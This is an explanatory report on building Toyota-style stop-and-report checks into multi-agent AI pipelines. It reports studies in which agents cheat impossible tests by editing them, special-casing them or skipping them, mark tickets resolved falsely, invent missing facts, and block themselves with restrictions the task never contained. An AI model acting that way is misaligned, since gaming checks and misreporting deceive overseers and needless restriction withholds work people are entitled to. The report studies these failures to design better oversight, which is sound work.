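At Daihatsu, where Ohno had once cut stocks to expose problems, engineers later hid them. In December 2023, when the company was a wholly owned subsidiary of Toyota, an independent committee reported on its certification tests, which show regulators that a model meets safety and other rules. The committee found 174 irregularities in 25 kinds of test, beyond those Daihatsu had admitted that spring. They affected three engines and 64 models, including some sold by Toyota. The earliest dated from 1989, and they became more common after 2014. In some crash tests, engineers had set off the airbags with a timer because the airbag control unit for the finished car wasn't ready.

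The committee put most of the responsibility on management. Development schedules were so tight and inflexible that engineers felt every test had to succeed the first time. One employee told the committee managers invited people to consult them about anything, then answered only "So?" or demanded to know whether the work would be on time.

The engineer had detected the problem at his station, since anyone who wires up a timer knows that the control unit is missing. But he had no alert he could raise that could delay the launch, and no manager who would respond by giving him more time. Nobody outside the test team was checking its work, so the managers above it could remain unaware of the problem. The first admissions came after a whistleblower went around the normal channels. Daihatsu then suspended shipments of all its models. This was a far larger stop than Toyota's during the 2010 recalls,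 when Toyota halted eight models and its president wrote that he had "pulled the andon cord for our company", as The Systems Thinker quotes him.

In 2019 the *Seattle Times* reported that Boeing planned to cut about 900 quality inspectors over two years and rely more on better tools and on mechanics to check their own work. Ohno made a similar change in 1949, but his workers also got the means to stop the line. A bad part in an aircraft can also kill hundreds of people, so a second check is worthwhile even when defects are very rare.

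In January 2024 a panel filling an unused door opening blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that workers at Boeing's factory had opened the panel to repair damaged rivets nearby and closed it without the four bolts that held it in place. Nobody had recorded the removal as required, so nothing prompted an inspector to check the bolts. The board blamed Boeing for inadequate training, guidance and oversight of this procedure. The Federal Aviation Administration then audited Boeing and its fuselage supplier and reported multiple failures to follow quality-control requirements. Experts working for the same regulator found that Boeing's employees were confused about how to report safety concerns and doubted that the company would protect them from retaliation.

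The first three channels worked for the rivets, since somebody found the damage, reported it and got it repaired. But the repair created a worse fault, which went undetected because the check depended on a form nobody had filled in. The investigators didn't find that the planned cuts caused this, and an extra inspector might not have known that anyone had opened the panel. Containment is unplanned and done in a hurry, so it needs its own standard and check.

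### Management by stress

Labour critics object to the andon for a different reason. In *Choosing Sides* (1988), Mike Parker and Jane Slaughter studied the NUMMI plant in California, which Toyota ran jointly with General Motors. They argued that managers in a traditional factory are happy when every light is green, but that under "management by stress" they take a green board to mean that workers have time to spare. Managers then speed up the line or take people away until workers start calling for help, fix the weakest points and push again. The board also lets everyone see which workers can't keep up.

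A small speed-up can have a large effect. Suppose that a job takes 50 seconds on average and that its times follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 4 seconds:

| Takt time | Cars per hour | Cycles that run late | Late cycles per car on a 60-station line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 60 | 0.6% | 0.4 |
| 56 seconds | 64 | 6.7% | 4 |
| 54 seconds | 67 | 16% | 9.5 |

Raising the speed by 7% produces nearly eleven times as many late jobs. A manager can use the calls from those jobs to find the stations that need a better tool, or he can leave everyone at 56 seconds and tell the slow workers to hurry. The lights look the same either way. Workers who expect to be told to hurry will learn to hide any time they save and the improvements that saved it.

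The usual reply comes from Paul Adler, who also studied NUMMI. In *Time-and-Motion Regained* (1993), he describes workers who timed their own jobs and wrote their own standards, under a contract that protected them from most layoffs. Absenteeism was far lower than when General Motors had run the plant alone, and more than 90% of workers said in company surveys that they were satisfied. But Adler also reports that workers were busy for about 57 seconds of each minute, up from about 45 under the old management. The critics were therefore right about the pace. In 1993 California's safety regulator cited the plant over ergonomic problems after a model change, and the company handled the next model more carefully.

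*Just Another Car Factory?* (Rinehart, Huxley and Robertson, 1997) describes a joint venture of General Motors and Suzuki in Ontario, where workers' early enthusiasm faded over several rounds of surveys and they went on strike in 1992. *The effects of lean production on worker job stress* (Conti and colleagues, 2006) surveyed 1,391 workers at 21 British sites and concluded that lean production isn't inherently stressful. Stress was higher where people worked at an intense pace, covered for absent colleagues or felt blamed for defects, and lower where they had support and took part in improvements. A survey taken at one time can't prove what caused the differences, but the pattern is consistent with Toyota's experience, as the company loosened its own standards after too many young workers had left.

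So the studies support the critics' claim that managers can use the andon to squeeze workers, and that some have, but not the stronger claim that the system can't work any other way. Much depends on whether workers have a say in the pace and keep some of the time they save.

### A checklist for an outsider

A visitor with a day in the plant and access to its records could check the following:

1. Time twenty calls. In a working system, somebody without a station of his own arrives before the cycle ends.
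2. Compare each station's calls with the defects found later. Many late discoveries and no calls mean that workers can't see the fault or won't report it.
3. With the management's agreement, put a harmless wrong part in a bin and see whether anyone calls.
4. Ask several workers what they last called about and what changed afterwards. "They fixed my bolt" describes containment, and "they gave me a rest for the bracket" describes a countermeasure.
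5. Find out who loses money or standing when the line stops, and who loses when a defect gets through.
6. Look in pockets, drawers and cupboards for private supplies.
7. Find the last time the line sped up and calls increased. Check whether the managers changed the jobs, slowed the line again or simply waited for the calls to stop.

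## Building checks into an AI worker's subtask

A line worker knows more about the job than the written standard says. She can see the stations on either side of hers, and if yesterday's brackets had a notch and today's don't, she will probably mention it. An AI worker has only the information the planner puts into its subtask and whatever it can look up.

Suppose a wholesaler wants to combine the price lists of 100 suppliers into one catalogue, and the planner makes each list a subtask. Before an AI worker can detect a defect, the planner has to supply three things:

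- A standard. Each product gets one row with its name, price and next delivery date, and the date has a fixed format.
- A check that measures the result against the standard. A short program counts the rows and rejects missing prices and impossible dates.
- Enough context for the AI worker to see when the instruction itself is wrong.

The context is the easiest to forget. Suppose AI workers are told in the instruction that suppliers write the month first. A British supplier lists a delivery date of 03/04/2026, meaning 3 April, and the AI worker records 4 March. The program accepts this because 4 March is a real date. A clerk who dealt with this supplier last month would remember that it puts the day first. An AI worker with the whole list may work this out from a later date such as 25/04/2026, but if the planner sends one row at a time, the AI worker handling the first date has no reason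 to suspect a mistake.

The planner could find many of these problems by doing a few lists by hand first, just as Toyota has people do a job by hand before automating it. A wrong instruction leads every AI worker that receives it to make the same mistake, like the drill that cuts every hole off-centre. If 20 of the suppliers are British, up to 20 lists will have wrong dates.

### How errors add up

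Suppose each list has a 99% chance of being correct and the errors are independent. The chance that the whole catalogue of 100 lists is free of errors is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. The calculation is the same for a chain of 100 steps where each step uses the previous result. If every step has a check that catches and corrects nine errors in ten, one step in 1,000 is still wrong, and the chance of a perfect result rises to 0.999¹⁰⁰, or 90%.

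This assumes that any error has the same chance of being caught. But a checker that shares the worker's misunderstanding will miss the same error every time. Let *b* be the share of errors that the checker can never see, and suppose it catches nine in ten of the rest. The error rate per step is then

0.01 × (*b* + 0.1 × (1 − *b*))

and the chance of getting through 100 steps without an error is:

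| Errors the checker can never see | One check | Two checks | Unlimited checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 99% | 100% |
| 20% | 76% | 81% | 82% |
| 50% | 58% | 60% | 61% |
| 80% | 44% | 45% | 45% |
| All | 37% | 37% | 37% |

If the checker cannot detect half the errors, running it again gains almost nothing. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) gives a general theory of this limit, which it calls a blind-spot ceiling. The theory uses the correlation between two verdicts on the same item, which is 0 if the verdicts are independent and 1 if the second always repeats the first. In the 50% row, two checks of the same wrong answer have a correlation of about 0.8.

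A checker can also damage good work. If it turns one good step in 1,000 into a bad one, the 90% in the first row drops to 82%.

### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) reports that MAKER, a system that uses small, checked subtasks, solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes at least 1,048,575 moves. The player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. In earlier tests, leading models that had to write out the whole solution rarely succeeded with more than five or six disks.

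MAKER gave each move to a separate AI worker running on GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model. Each worker received the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. It returned the next move and the new position, which went to the next worker.

The system checked each step by voting. It asked for the same move repeatedly until one answer was *k* votes ahead of every other. If a single answer is right with probability *p*, and all the wrong answers are identical (the worst case), the vote picks the right one with probability

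1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*)

About one in 1,000 short answers was wrong. At that rate, accepting the first answer each time would give practically no chance of a perfect run. Requiring an answer to lead by two votes would raise the chance to 35%, and requiring a lead of three would raise it to 99.9%. Meyerson and colleagues required a lead of three, and the run contained no errors.

Before counting votes, MAKER also discarded any answer that was in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Roughly one in ten answers longer than about 700 tokens was wrong. An overlong answer, like the bracket job that takes 40 seconds instead of 25, can be recognized as abnormal before anyone has found a defect. The researchers had first used a program to repair badly formatted answers. Discarding them worked better, because repairing them left more steps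 on which the first two votes were both wrong.

Small subtasks also kept the voting affordable, since two long answers agree only if every step matches. By the researchers' formula, a million-step job with a 1% error rate per step costs about twice as much when split into 100-step subtasks as when split into single steps. With 1,000-step subtasks, it costs more than 10,000 times as much as with single steps.

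Voting works only when the right answer is more common than any wrong one. In two trial runs on the same 10,000 steps, the model never got the same step wrong twice, so the errors were nearly independent. Voting increases the error rate on steps where the model most often gives a particular wrong answer. If it gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time, accepting the first answer to lead by three votes selects that wrong answer 77% of the time.

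The puzzle was also unusually well suited to voting, because every position has one correct next move under the given strategy, so the system could compare votes exactly. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy and divided the puzzle into steps themselves. They say they were testing whether AI workers could carry out a plan, which is easier than making one. They acknowledge that an ordinary program could also have solved the puzzle.

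Copying prices into the catalogue is similar enough that voting should help. Voting would not fix the British dates, because AI workers with the same wrong instruction would all vote for 4 March. It would also fail for product descriptions, since two good descriptions rarely match word for word. Meyerson and colleagues suggest that a model could judge whether two answers mean the same thing, but that model could also be wrong. The result strongly supports using small subtasks and voting when the planner can say exactly what a right answer is, but only weakly supports using them for other work.

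Much office work is hard to check automatically. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes software as something of an exception, because a program can check the output and errors surface quickly. In law, a qualified practitioner has to assess the result. A long plan may have no correct answer to compare it with, and an early mistake affects every later step.

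### Reviews by the same model or another one

The simplest check for work with a vague standard is to ask the AI worker to review its own answer. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested 14 open-source models that had not been trained to reason at length before answering. Tsui placed the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer, and counted how often the model still reached the right result. The "blind spot" is

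1 − (success rate with the error in its own answer) / (success rate with the error in the user's message)

Tsui measured each model's "blind spot", the relative drop in its success rate when an error was its own instead of the user's. A model that succeeded 80% of the time with the user's errors and 28% with its own would have a blind spot of 65%, close to the average of 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89%, so the models often had the knowledge to correct the error but didn't use it. Tsui attributes this to training examples that almost never showed a correction. Examples written by reasoning models contain many corrections, so the blind spot may be much lower for current AI workers.

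The 64.5% is easy to misread. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades* describes the errors as the models' own, but Tsui had inserted them. When Tsui instead used errors that models had made, and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. A planner therefore shouldn't expect a fresh session to remove most mistakes, since the model may often not know the right answer.

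Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, tested fresh sessions on less exact work by planting five errors in each of 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts and having Claude Opus 4.6 review them. One review in the original session found 28% of the errors, and one in a fresh session found 27%. The fresh session raised fewer false alarms, but its overall score was not significantly better. The fresh-session review clearly beat a second review in the original session, so a planner who wants a second look should start a new session for it.

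The fresh reviews found 48% of the factual errors but only 13% of those involving the setting in which someone would use the piece. They also produced about three findings per piece that matched none of the errors Song had planted, though some of these may have been real faults.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) added reviewers from OpenAI and Google in a second experiment on the same pieces. Two fresh reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the 150 planted errors, while one by Claude and one by a different model found 56.7%, or about 21 more errors. The mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside reviewer, so the gain may have come from the outside reviewer's ability rather than its difference from Claude. A lightweight Google model did no better than Claude at reviewing Claude's work.

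Song wrote both papers alone, and neither has passed peer review. Song excluded one of three sets of self-reviews because its records could not be verified. Including it would have made the fresh session look significantly better than self-review.

Using another company's model doesn't guarantee different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. More accurate models agreed on their mistakes even more often. Errors in the answer key could explain part of this, because two models that both gave the right answer would be marked wrong together. Still, shared mistakes weaken checking, because a model acting as judge tends to accept a wrong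 answer that it would have given itself.

The planner can measure the blind spot for a particular job by giving the checker work with known errors and counting the errors it misses every time. Real errors from earlier jobs are better than planted ones, because Tsui's results suggest that models catch planted errors much more easily.

### Choosing a check

Automatic tests are usually the best place to start, since they take little compute and don't share the model's misunderstandings unless a model writes them. Even a format check can help. *MASLab* (2025) found that in a system of several AI agents using a small model, format errors caused 53% of the failures on one set of questions and 57% on another set, in mathematics. Larger models probably make fewer format errors, but a program can catch them with almost no compute. Tests also give an AI worker outside feedback it can use to correct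 its mistakes. The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024) concluded that self-correction works when such feedback is reliable.

A failed test can also block the next step. Andon, an open-source project named after Toyota's lights, does this for AI workers that write software. According to *Andon Brings Toyota's Factory Floor Discipline to AI Coding Agents*, a news article, Andon detects a failure and blocks the commands that send code to a shared repository or put it into use. It then makes the AI worker go through the five whys before trying again. The article gives no measurements of how well this works. The block resembles the air pads that stop a machine tool from starting on a badly seated part. The five whys are no more reliable here than on the line, because an AI worker can also stop at a convenient answer.

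The article also describes AI workers that rewrite a test to fit their broken code. The planner should therefore write the important tests, or at least keep the AI worker from changing them. Limiting access to the tests reduced cheating in ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks whose tests contradict the instructions. Having another copy of the same model write the tests only partly solves the problem. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that when one model builds, defends and tests software, it fails to test for the flaws it tends to overlook while building.

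Deming's rule, adjusted as before for checks that miss some defects, gives a break-even rate for each kind of check. Suppose an escaped defect costs $40 and a person's time costs $1 a minute:

| Check | Cost per result | Defects caught | Break-even defects per 100 results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic test | $0.01 | 50% | 0.05 |
| Model review, ignoring false alarms | $0.10 | 27% | 0.9 |
| Model review, with three false alarms that each take a person a minute | $3.10 | 27% | 29 |
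| Human review | $5.00 | 80% | 16 |

The 27% and the three false alarms come from Song's fresh reviews, and the other figures are invented. The model's fee hardly matters once a person has to deal with its false alarms. The planner could have the AI worker deal with them instead, but the worker might then spoil good work. If each escaped defect costs $4,000, all the break-even rates are a hundred times lower, and even a noisy review is worthwhile for work that is nearly always right.

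Using a stronger checker reduces errors only up to a point. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) found that a leading model wrongly accepted some mathematics answers and wrongly rejected others, even though mathematics has definite right answers. In its analysis, combining several checkers greatly reduced the remaining errors but was expensive, while random audits by a perfect checker were cheap but removed few errors.

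As with the broken tool on the line, sampling works much better when many results share one fault. If 20 of the 100 suppliers are British and the planner reads ten finished lines at random, there is a 90% chance that at least one is for a British supplier. Once the planner spots a wrong date, correcting the instruction fixes all 20.

### What only the finished product can show

Like Toyota's floor mats and pedals, 100 lists that each meet their standard can still cause trouble together:

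- One supplier's prices include tax and another's don't. Both AI workers copied them correctly, but nobody can compare them.
- Two suppliers sell the same screw under different names, so it appears twice. Merging duplicates was nobody's subtask.
- Each AI worker rounds to the nearest cent, as instructed. A screw that costs 1.4 cents becomes a 1-cent screw, and an order for 20,000 of them comes out at $200 instead of $280.
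- The wholesaler wanted to find the cheapest supplier including delivery, and the plan never asked for delivery charges.

Studies of AI agents working together report similar failures. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents MAST, a classification of failures built from the records of seven such systems. It has 14 kinds of failure in three groups: poor system design, agents working at cross purposes, and weak checking of the result. The researchers developed MAST on 150 records, and people who classified failures independently agreed closely. The researchers then applied it to more than 1,600 records, according to the paper's conference abstract.

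Many of the systems had a checker, but it was superficial. For example, a checker that only confirms that a chess program runs will pass one that lets a rook move diagonally. Adding a check against the overall objective improved task success by 15.6% in one test. Most of the systems used models from around 2024, so the frequencies are probably out of date. A better model would make fewer mistakes, but a superficial checker would still miss the rest.

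Later work finds related problems. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) lists "delegation without integration" as a failure and matches it to MAST's category for agents that ignore one another's input. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecast that passed through several agents in turn. The later agents gave a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. In another case, agents criticised each other's answers and persuaded the one with the right answer to abandon it. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) warn that individually safe agents may not be safe together.

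The planner therefore still has to check the finished product against the original purpose. For the catalogue, a good test is to price several of last month's orders with it and compare the totals with what the wholesaler paid. This could reveal the tax, rounding and delivery problems together, and no AI worker could have run it on a single list. If the planner saves each subtask's instruction, result and test record, it can trace a wrong total back to the list that caused it.

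## Getting an AI worker to stop and a human to answer

Suppose an AI worker with one of the British price lists reaches the date 25/04/2026 and realises that its instruction has the day and the month the wrong way round. The planner needs it to stop and report the mistake. If it quietly switched the order for its whole list, its own result would be correct, but the planner wouldn't learn that the instruction was wrong, just as the hospital that Tucker and Edmondson studied didn't learn about the missing linen. The AI workers with the other British lists would each have to notice the mistake for themselves, and a worker whose list had no day later than the 12th would see no sign of it.

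### Tests that no honest answer can pass

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured what AI agents do when their instructions contradict the tests in *ImpossibleBench*. They had a model alter the tests in two established sets of programming tasks. In the "one-off" version, one test requires a wrong value, so a function that should return 2 passes only if it returns 3. In the "conflicting" version, the tests require both values. No program that follows the written specification can pass, so every pass counts as cheating and the ideal score is zero.

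One set had 103 programming puzzles, and the other had 349 repairs to real software. For the repairs, the researchers confirmed that neither the original correct repair nor an empty one could pass the altered tests. They told the agents to put the specification first, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong.

GPT-5, the strongest model in the study, still cheated on 76% of the one-off repairs and 54% of the conflicting ones, but on only 2.9% of the one-off puzzles. Agents generally cheated more on repairs that were easy in their original form, so a planner can't expect simple subtasks to prevent cheating.

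Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the test. GPT-5 and o3, another OpenAI model, used a wider range of tricks. They wrote objects that count as equal to anything, functions that give a different answer the second time they are called, and code that recognises the test and returns the expected result.

Reviewers often miss this kind of cheating. When Zhong and colleagues had other models read the records of the work, the models caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on the puzzles but only 42% to 65% on the repairs. In one case, an agent kept an outdated setting that it had been told to replace, and the reviewing model accepted its explanation that this was for "backward compatibility".

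The researchers tried several ways to reduce the cheating:

- Stricter wording. On the conflicting puzzles, GPT-5's cheating fell from 92% with a loose prompt to 1% with one that told it to stop and explain any flawed test. With the same strict prompt, o3 still cheated 33% of the time. On the conflicting repairs, strict wording only reduced GPT-5's rate from 66% to 54% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%.
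- Less access to the tests. Hiding them almost eliminated cheating, but the agents also solved fewer of the original tasks. Letting agents read the tests without changing them avoided most of that loss. It worked well against Opus 4.1, which mainly edited tests, but the other tricks remained possible.
- Fewer attempts. Allowing several submissions, with feedback after each failure, raised the average success rate on the original repairs from 80% to 83%. It also raised cheating on the conflicting ones from 33% to 38%.
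- A way to call for help. The researchers told agents to submit the phrase "flag_for_human_intervention" if they found an error in the task, and ended the run when one did. On the conflicting repairs, GPT-5's cheating fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Opus 4.1's changed much less.

The strict prompt had already told agents to stop, but they had no way to do so, because the set-up made them complete a fixed number of turns and sent every failed attempt back to them. The flag gave them a way to stop, and it only slightly reduced their success on the original tasks. If they had often used it to avoid honest work, that success rate would have fallen further.

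The cheating rate counts only runs that passed. In the other runs, the agent may have flagged the contradiction or simply failed, and the planner learns about the contradiction only if the agent flagged it.

Developers have since replaced all these models, so a planner should repeat the test on the current one by planting a contradiction in a few subtasks and counting how many the model flags. The behaviour still appeared after GPT-5's release. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, analysed Reddit posts about AI agents from January 2025 to June 2026. In one, a user had asked an agent to make failing tests pass, and the agent marked the tests to be skipped.

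### The threshold for asking

An AI worker that stopped at every doubt would be of little use. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive a rule for when it should stop. Let *p* be the chance that its answer is right, *c*ₗ the cost of asking a human and *c*_w the cost of a wrong answer. Acting costs (1 − *p*)*c*_w on average, while asking always costs *c*ₗ. The worker should therefore escalate when

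*p* < 1 − *c*ₗ/*c*_w

Deming's inequality also applies to questions, with the cost of asking in place of the cost of inspection. If a question takes up $5 of somebody's time and an error costs $40, a worker should ask when it is less than 87.5% sure (1 − 5/40). At 80%, acting would cost $8 on average, so the worker should ask. At 95%, acting would cost only $2 on average, so it should act.

The rule assumes the human's answer is always right. If one answer in twenty is wrong, errors add an average of $2 to the $5 cost of asking, and the threshold drops to 82.5%.

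It also assumes that the worker can judge its own chances of success. A worker that overestimates them by ten percentage points will act whenever its true chance is above 77.5%. At 77.5%, acting costs $9 on average, $4 more than asking.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models, a smaller and a larger one from each of four families. The models had to predict whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would judge a comment toxic, or which of two films somebody would prefer. The researchers told the model how accurate a simple statistical rule was in cases like the one in front of it. The model made its prediction, then chose whether to act on it or pass the case to a human. They could then estimate the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time:

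| Model | Accuracy at which it escalates half the time |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B | Above 100% |

A figure above 100% means that, on the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half of its cases even when it was certain to be right. None of these thresholds is wrong in itself, because the researchers had not yet told the models what an error would cost. But the differences matter to a planner who changes models. If escalating a case costs $5 and an error costs $40, GPT-5-nano happens to have about the right threshold. GPT-5-mini would usually act on an answer with a 60% chance of being right, risking an average loss of $16 to save $5. Neither a model's size nor its family predicted its threshold.

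The models also estimated their own accuracy poorly. The researchers inferred each model's estimate from how often it escalated when they gave it no accuracy figure. These self-estimates averaged between 76% and 97%, while the models were right 75% to 80% of the time. GPT-5-mini's average self-estimate of 80% was close to its actual accuracy of 78%, but it underestimated its accuracy by 38 points in one group of loan cases and overestimated it by 27 points in one group of comments. A planner therefore has to check calibration separately for each kind of subtask.

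The researchers then told two of the models that an error cost four times as much as a question, which makes the right threshold 75%. They also varied how much the models reasoned before deciding:

| What the model got | Right choices, Qwen3.5-9B | Right choices, GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| The cost ratio | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

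The cost ratio alone hardly helped Qwen3.5-9B, apparently because the model needed to work out what the ratio implied before answering. Fine-tuning worked better still. The researchers trained the model on worked examples that got the error rate from the stated accuracy, multiplied it by the cost ratio and compared the result with 1. The model then chose correctly in every test except one borderline case, even on the film questions, which were not in its training.

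When the researchers removed the stated accuracy, however, the fine-tuned model made up a figure, and its score dropped to about 84%. It had learned the arithmetic but not how to estimate its own accuracy. The planner can supply that estimate from past work. If 30 of the last 200 scanned price lists contained an error, an AI worker with a scanned list starts with an 85% chance of being right. It should ask unless it has other evidence that the list is correct.

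### Rewarding a report that helps somebody else

The threshold covers an AI worker's doubts about its own answer. But suppose a worker listing prices notices that a supplier's prices include tax, which doesn't affect its list but will spoil a later comparison. If the worker is scored only on the list, it gains nothing by mentioning the tax, and it loses if it stops to report the problem and the planner counts the stopped subtask as a failure.

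Suppose the planner gives 1 point for a correct list, 0 for a wrong one and *r* points for stopping to ask. A worker that maximises its score will ask when its chance of being right is less than *r*. Setting *r* at 0.875 gives the worker the 87.5% threshold without telling it anything about costs. This works for the dates, where the worker might get its own list wrong, but not for the tax, where it is sure it will score 1 and so would never stop for 0.875.

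The planner has to reward that report on top of the score for the list. The calculation is the same as for the line worker who risks embarrassment over a false alarm. If a confirmed report earns 1 point and a false alarm loses 0.25, the AI worker should report anything with more than a 0.25/1.25, or 20%, chance of being a fault. If false alarms lose no points, it should report everything. The reward should cover only faults in what the worker received, or the worker could earn points by creating a fault and then reporting it.

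An AI worker that keeps no memory can't learn from a past bonus. Points change its behaviour when a developer uses them to train the model. A planner who rents a trained model can still state in the subtask that a list with a well-founded report counts as complete, and can avoid measures that penalise stopping. One post that Mittal and colleagues collected describes an agent that was judged on how quickly it resolved customer support tickets and began marking them as resolved before customers had confirmed that their problems were fixed.

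*MONA* (Farquhar and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, addresses a related problem in training. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards a model for the outcome of a whole sequence of steps, so the model can learn an early step that does nothing except make a later reward easier to get. The MONA method rewards each step only for its immediate result and for an overseer's judgment of whether it looks useful in the longer run.

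In one experiment, a model wrote the tests for a program and then the program itself. It learned to write tests that were easy to pass under ordinary training, but not under MONA. The other experiments involved a loan decision, in which a model could pass hidden information from one step to the next, and a simple grid world with a camera that the agent could block. All the experiments were small, and none tested whether a model would report a fault it had found.

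A planner who scores each subtask separately does something similar. This scoring removes the worker's reason to rig later steps, but also its reason to protect them. A model scored this way will learn to report the tax only if the overseer approves of the report when the model makes it.

### Inventing, waiting and asking too often

An AI worker that reaches an impossible subtask may also carry on as if it were possible. In *MIRAGE-Bench*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) collected moments when agents tend to do this. They stopped each task just before the critical decision, saved everything the agent could see, and gave it to different models. Another model then judged whether each next action was faithful to that material.

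In one case, an agent needed a list of the people at a meeting. The colleague it contacted asked which department had organised it, but the agent had no information about this. DeepSeek's chat model replied that it was the Engineering department. Gemini 2.5 Flash told the user that it couldn't continue without the answer.

When the user's goal was unachievable, for example because a form lacked the field the agent was supposed to fill in, the models invented something in 35% to 65% of cases. When the instructions were ambiguous or misleading, as with the British dates, the range was 5% to 49%. The researchers suspect that chatbot training causes this, since it teaches models to produce a plausible reply even when information is missing.

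The models date from 2025 or earlier. The researchers chose moments likely to cause trouble, so the rates in ordinary work would be much lower. The judging model agreed with human reviewers only about 76% of the time, which makes small differences between models unreliable.

More recent models can also err by holding back. In *OptionWorld*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had six current systems look after simulated household and work matters for 60 days, such as an insurance premium that the insurer wrongly listed as unpaid. Of the 1,936 failures they classified by main cause, 18.9% came from the agent imposing a restriction on itself that the task didn't contain. The share was 2.4% for OpenAI's Astra and 29.8% for Qwen. After one agent had a request rejected, it wrote itself a note that it must wait for another record, although the rejection included no such requirement, and it was still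 waiting days later.

Some agents found a problem but told nobody who could help. Grok, xAI's model, correctly identified 289 problems in time but took no effective action on 128 of them. In one case, it found that two records disagreed about a supplier's payment, noted the conflict and set itself a reminder. DeepSeek found the same conflict, obtained confirmation and took the approved action before the deadline.

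These agents kept notes from day to day, unlike the AI workers in this report. When Zhang and colleagues gave agents a note that wrongly forbade them to contact somebody, the agents started asking again once the note was corrected. But a planner's standing instruction, such as "do not contact the supplier", could similarly stop an AI worker from asking anyone, so the planner should say whom it may ask.

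Agents can also ask too much. Even so, in *HAS-BENCH* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), letting agents consult a simulated human raised task completion by an average of 8.4 percentage points compared with working alone. GPT-4.1's success on research tasks rose from 13% to 67%, while a small Llama model gained nothing because it couldn't use the answers.

In one task, a customer wanted to change to the cheapest economy flights. The agent working alone wrongly kept the original business-class cabin. When it could ask, it checked the cabin with the customer and got it right.

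On coding tasks, GPT-4.1's questions about missing information scored 0.99 out of 1 for being precise and necessary. Its requests for approval scored only 0.15 for being well timed and warranted, and many of them seem to have been unnecessary. It scored 0.20 for how well it used the feedback it received. GPT-4.1 also served as the simulated human and the judge, so real people might have rated the questions differently.

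Users complain more about agents that don't ask than about agents that ask unnecessarily. Of the 6,623 failures Mittal and colleagues found in the Reddit posts, 276 (4.2%) involved an agent taking a consequential step without checking, and 81 (1.2%) involved an agent asking when it should have continued. These are shares of complaints, and people are more likely to post about a deleted file than an unnecessary question. In their survey of 73 experienced users, those who rated unnecessary questions gave them an average severity of 1.9 out of 5. Failing to ask was among the failures users considered both serious and hard to notice.

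A study of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is more useful for actual rates. Anthropic can link the requests in a session, so it can see what makes people or the agent stop the work. On the most complex goals, Claude asked for clarification in 16.4% of turns and people interrupted it in 7.1%, according to Cosmic, a software company. The Decoder reports that some form of human oversight accompanied 87% of agents' actions on simple tasks and 67% on complex ones. People therefore oversaw a smaller share of the complex work, which makes the agent's own questions more important there. The figures don't show whether Claude asked at the right moments.

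### Enough people to answer

Suppose a planner has 50 AI workers, each completing 12 subtasks an hour. They escalate 10% of them, and an answer takes three minutes:

- Subtasks per hour: 50 × 12 = 600
- Questions per hour: 600 × 10% = 60
- Minutes of answering per hour: 60 × 3 = 180

Three people would have to answer questions every minute of every hour. Questions don't arrive evenly, so any time that these people spend idle is lost, and the backlog keeps growing. The planner needs more than three. If questions arrive at random and answer times vary widely around the three-minute average, standard queueing formulas give the following:

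| People answering | Time each is busy | Questions that have to wait | Average wait over all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | All, eventually | Keeps growing |
| 4 | 75% | 51% | 92 seconds |
| 5 | 60% | 24% | 21 seconds |
| 6 | 50% | 10% | 6 seconds |

With five people, each covers ten AI workers, which is about the upper end of Toyota's team sizes. But each person is busy 60% of the time, compared with about 6% for the team leader on the illustrative line, so they have much less time to look into causes.

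The planner can tolerate longer waits than a car plant. A stopped AI worker doesn't halt the other 49 unless they need its result, and it may be able to finish the rest of its list and hold back only the doubtful rows. Four people might therefore be enough for work that isn't urgent.

The number of people needed to answer questions depends on the AI workers' threshold for asking. If a new model escalates 30% of subtasks instead of 10%, answering takes 540 minutes of people's time each hour, enough to keep nine people busy without a pause. If the planner has only two people, they can answer questions on at most 40 of the 600 subtasks. The AI workers should then ask only where the chance of an error multiplied by its cost is highest. The $5 estimate for the cost of asking is then too low, because each question also takes time away from another one.

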